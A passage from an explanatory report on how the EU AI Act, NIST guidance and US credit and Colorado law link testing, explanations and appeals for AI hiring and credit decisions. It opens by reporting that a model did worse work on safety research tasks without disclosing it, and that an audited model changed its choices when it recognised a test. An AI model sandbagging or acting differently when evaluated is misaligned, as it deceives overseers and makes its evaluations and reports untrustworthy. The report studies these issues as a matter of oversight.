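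Models can also hide behavior that nobody deliberately introduced. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the test conversations. In 43% of them, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5, it found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Such signs can be present even when the written reasoning never mentions a test, so the tools provided information that the model's explanations might have left out. But cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour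 changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell how far a good audit result applies to ordinary use.

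## What the EU AI Act and similar rules require of testing

Researchers and companies set up most of the feedback loops described so far by choice. The EU AI Act (official text on EUR-Lex) will make parts of such loops compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that employers use to "analyse and filter job applications".

Suppose a company sells a filter that reads 500 job applications and recommends 50 people for interview, and an applicant named Marta is not among them. The Act calls the company the provider and the employer who uses the filter the deployer. Most of the duties that could help Marta will not begin until 2 December 2027, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

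### Testing before release

Article 9 requires the provider of a hiring filter to test it before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, the provider might decide that the filter must find at least 80% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would interview, and that its impact ratio for women must be at least 0.8. Setting these requirements in advance stops the provider from choosing a flattering metric after seeing the results. But the provider sets the thresholds itself, and for this kind of system it also assesses its own compliance.

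Article 9 doesn't require the provider to ask recruiters or applicants about the results, but the tests must also show that the filter meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including those on interpreting outputs and human oversight. A lenient regulator might accept a few paragraphs in the manual as proof of this, while a strict one could ask for evidence that recruiters notice bad recommendations when they see the filter's explanations. The provider could get that evidence by planting a defect in a copy of the filter.

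EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and disability, which the provider needs to check the filter for bias. Article 4a of the AI Act, added in 2026, lets the provider use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may not give anyone else access to the data, so an outside tester would find it hard to repeat the check.

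### Trying the filter on real applicants

The provider can first try the filter in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting that Article 57 requires national authorities to offer. Article 60 also allows tests on real applicants outside a sandbox, and Article 61 generally requires their informed consent. The provider must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, that they can leave, and how to ask for the filter's recommendation to be reversed or disregarded.

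This is a feedback loop, since a person's objection can change the outcome. Oddly, the Act does not give Marta the same way to object once the filter is on sale. Even people in the trial have no right under Article 61 to learn why the filter rejected them, so they may not know whether to object. The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse. If applicants with long gaps in their careers tend to refuse, testers will learn little about how the filter treats them.

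### What the recruiter can see and change

Article 13 requires the filter to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must cover the filter's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the filter be able to interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and "disregard, override or reverse" it.

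Here the Act does connect explanation to feedback, because the recruiter gets both the information and the power to act on it. However, a recruiter who reads only the 50 recommended applications can remove people from the shortlist but will never find Marta, whose application is among the 450 rejected. If the filter has wrongly rejected 20 good applicants, a recruiter who also reads a random 45 of the rejected applications will find about two of those 20.

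Overriding the filter for Marta would also leave it unchanged for the next applicant. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the filter and, "where relevant", inform the provider, but an employer could easily treat a single override as routine. The provider might never learn about a fault that recruiters at 30 companies had each corrected once.

### Monitoring, incidents and complaints

Once the filter is released, Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how it performs. The provider must use these data to update its assessment of the risks under Article 9. Overrides and complaints could lead to improvements this way, but the article does not specifically require the provider to collect either. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans, and the template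 could include both.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Such incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory filter could qualify. But someone first has to notice the discrimination. Marta knows only about her own rejection, and the provider may not know the gender or ethnicity of the people its customers reject.

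Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account in its work. The article does not entitle the person who complained to a new decision.

If the filter's provider also developed the general-purpose AI model behind it, the supervisor is usually the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to act on a complaint before it opens a formal investigation, and to order the company to explain the system. Marta's complaint could therefore lead to a much better explanation than she could get herself, but the company would give that explanation to the AI Office rather than to her.

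### The rejected applicant's explanation

Article 86 gives Marta a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". She has this right if the employer based a decision on the filter's output, the decision significantly affected her, and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a recruiter made the final decision. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR did for CK.

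The employer might tell Marta that the filter ranked her low because she had no recent experience, and that a recruiter accepted the ranking. If the filter had misread a date on her CV, this explanation could help her spot the mistake. But Article 86 does not entitle her to submit the right date and have the employer decide again. It also does not require the employer to tell the provider that the filter misreads dates.

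| Person or company | Information under the Act | Possible response under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiter | How to interpret the output (Article 13) | Override the filter (14) |
| Applicant in a trial | What the trial involves (61) | Leave, or ask for the recommendation to be reversed (61) |
| Rejected applicant | The filter's role and the main elements of the decision (86) | Complain to an authority about a breach of the Act (85) |
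| Provider | Data on how the filter performs in use (72) | Update its risk measures (9) |

### What the Act means by "feedback loops"

The Act uses the term "feedback loops" in a different sense. Article 15, which covers systems that continue to learn after release, defines them as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

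For example, suppose equal numbers of older and younger people apply, all equally qualified, and 40% of those the filter recommends are older. The employer hires from the recommended group, and the provider retrains the filter on the people hired. If each retraining multiplies the odds against older applicants by a further factor of 1.5, their share of recommendations drops to 31% and then to 23%, even if nobody submits a comment.

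Users' feedback can create such a loop too, as the ratings of ChatGPT's answers did. A hiring filter that learned from recruiters' ratings could pick up their prejudices this way. Article 15 would require the provider to deal with that, but not to ask recruiters or applicants for their opinions.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 9, 13, 14, 15 and 26. According to the National Law Review, the postponement applies to AI used in employment.

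Articles 72, 73, 85 and 86 are outside those sections, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to them. But Articles 72, 73 and 86 concern high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says that enforcement since August covers general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency rules and AI literacy. It doesn't mention monitoring of high-risk systems or explanations for affected people. Marta would probably have little success relying on Article 86 today, though the wording is open to interpretation.

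| Duty or right | Articles | Start for a hiring filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing, information for deployers, oversight | 9, 13, 14, 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| National sandboxes | 57 | In operation by 2 August 2027 |
| Real-world tests with consent | 60, 61 | 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring, incident reports, explanations | 72, 73, 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper, but unclear in practice |
| Complaints | 85 | 2 August 2026, for rules already in force |

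Complaints can already be useful, because some of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. One bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work, so an applicant could complain about a tool that claims to read emotions in video interviews.

Many filters will still be exempt from the new duties in December 2027, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date. The European Union has clarified that providers may also keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers' filters have no such deadline. This gives providers a reason to ignore complaints, since redesigning an old filter in response may mean having to meet all the requirements.

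### One technical standard out of many

The Act leaves many details to harmonised standards. If a provider follows such a standard, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

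The first standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which seems exaggerated, because a provider could follow good procedures and still produce explanations that no recruiter understands.

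The other standards were still in development in October. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to the national standards bodies for comment in May. It could influence what regulators accept as adequate testing under Article 9, including whether providers have to test explanations on real users.

Applicants and recruiters have good reason to want a say in these standards, but they can't easily influence a process they can't follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

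### A voluntary framework that counts appeals

The AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) connects feedback to testing more directly. Its Measure 3.3 says that organisations should have processes for people to "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and should build these processes into the metrics they use to evaluate the system.

An employer could apply this by recording how many rejected applicants appeal and how many succeed. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rejected applicants appeal and 12 win. If eight of the 12 had a foreign degree that the filter failed to recognise, the provider would know what to fix and could test the next version on similar applications.

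A low number of appeals might only mean that people don't know they can appeal. NIST therefore suggests also measuring how many people know about the feedback process and how many use it. It recommends comparing users' feedback with the organisation's own measurements. It also suggests asking support staff about cases in which an explanation was not enough to trace an error. Their answers would help a developer identify explanations that can't be acted on. The AI Act has no equally specific provision.

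But the framework is voluntary, and these are only suggestions. NIST is also revising it, so the wording may change.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law has required explanations for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, an applicant who is refused a loan is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

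However, the official commentary on the regulation says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Cheon and colleagues' applicant, whose income would have had to fall for the model to approve the loan, might therefore receive a notice that lists only "income" and wrongly conclude that the income was too low.

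The commentary also lets lenders choose between different ways of selecting the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified. Another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose someone gets 20 points for income and 10 for credit history:

| | Income | Credit history | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 | |
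| Average among people who just qualified | 30 | 15 | Income, 10 points short |
| Average among all applicants | 25 | 22 | Credit history, 12 points short |

Both notices would be accurate under the rules, but they would lead the applicant to fix different things. The choice of baseline causes the same problem for Shapley values.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. In 2022 it said lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to understand. In 2023 it warned them not to pick the nearest item on a standard checklist if that was not the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The law and the regulation remain in force, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to get those reasons from a complex model.

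People who receive a credit notice have no general right to appeal the refusal to the lender, although a separate law lets them dispute errors in their credit reports. Colorado links explanations more closely to corrections and appeals, and also covers hiring. Its 2024 AI law would have given people the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where feasible. The state has since replaced that law with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps the basic combination of explanation, correction and human review. An applicant like Marta would have a clearer way to get a misread date fixed in Colorado than under the EU AI Act.

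### Whether to demand explanations or proof of performance

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should rely less on explanations and give the central role to validation, meaning evidence that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They point out that explanations are often unreliable and can make people trust wrong advice. Explaining a complex model can also be expensive and may reduce its accuracy. A medical tool that has proved reliable in good tests can be useful even if nobody can explain how it reaches a diagnosis.

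One approach sorts AI systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. A system that is explainable but not yet valid belongs in a sandbox, where its developers can improve it. A system that is valid but not explainable may be acceptable with safeguards such as liability for harm. Under this approach, systems that are neither valid nor explainable are the worst, and regulators may sometimes have to ban them.

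The experiments with planted defects support much of this argument, since direct tests exposed faults that people given explanations often missed. But validation can also miss faults when the test data share a shortcut with the training data, as the sugar-beet images did. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems and validation to continue after release. Both would help, especially if the evaluators used data from other sources.

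A bigger problem is that good average performance does not help someone the system has wronged. If a validated filter is right about 95% of applicants, it misjudges 500 of every 10,000. The validation doesn't show whether Marta is one of the 500, and an employer might cite the 95% as a reason not to look at her application again. To contest the rejection, she needs to know which facts the filter used and to reach someone who can change the decision.

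Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel accept part of this objection. They say that validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque, and that developers should provide explanations where the costs are reasonable and the benefits significant. They give the example of a credit-scoring system whose opacity prevents people from identifying or challenging its bias.

Regulators can require both validation and explanations. Validation is the better basis for deciding whether the filter should be on sale, while Marta needs an explanation for her appeal. Regulators could also require providers to validate the explanations by checking whether they match the filter's behaviour and whether applicants who receive them can find errors in their records.
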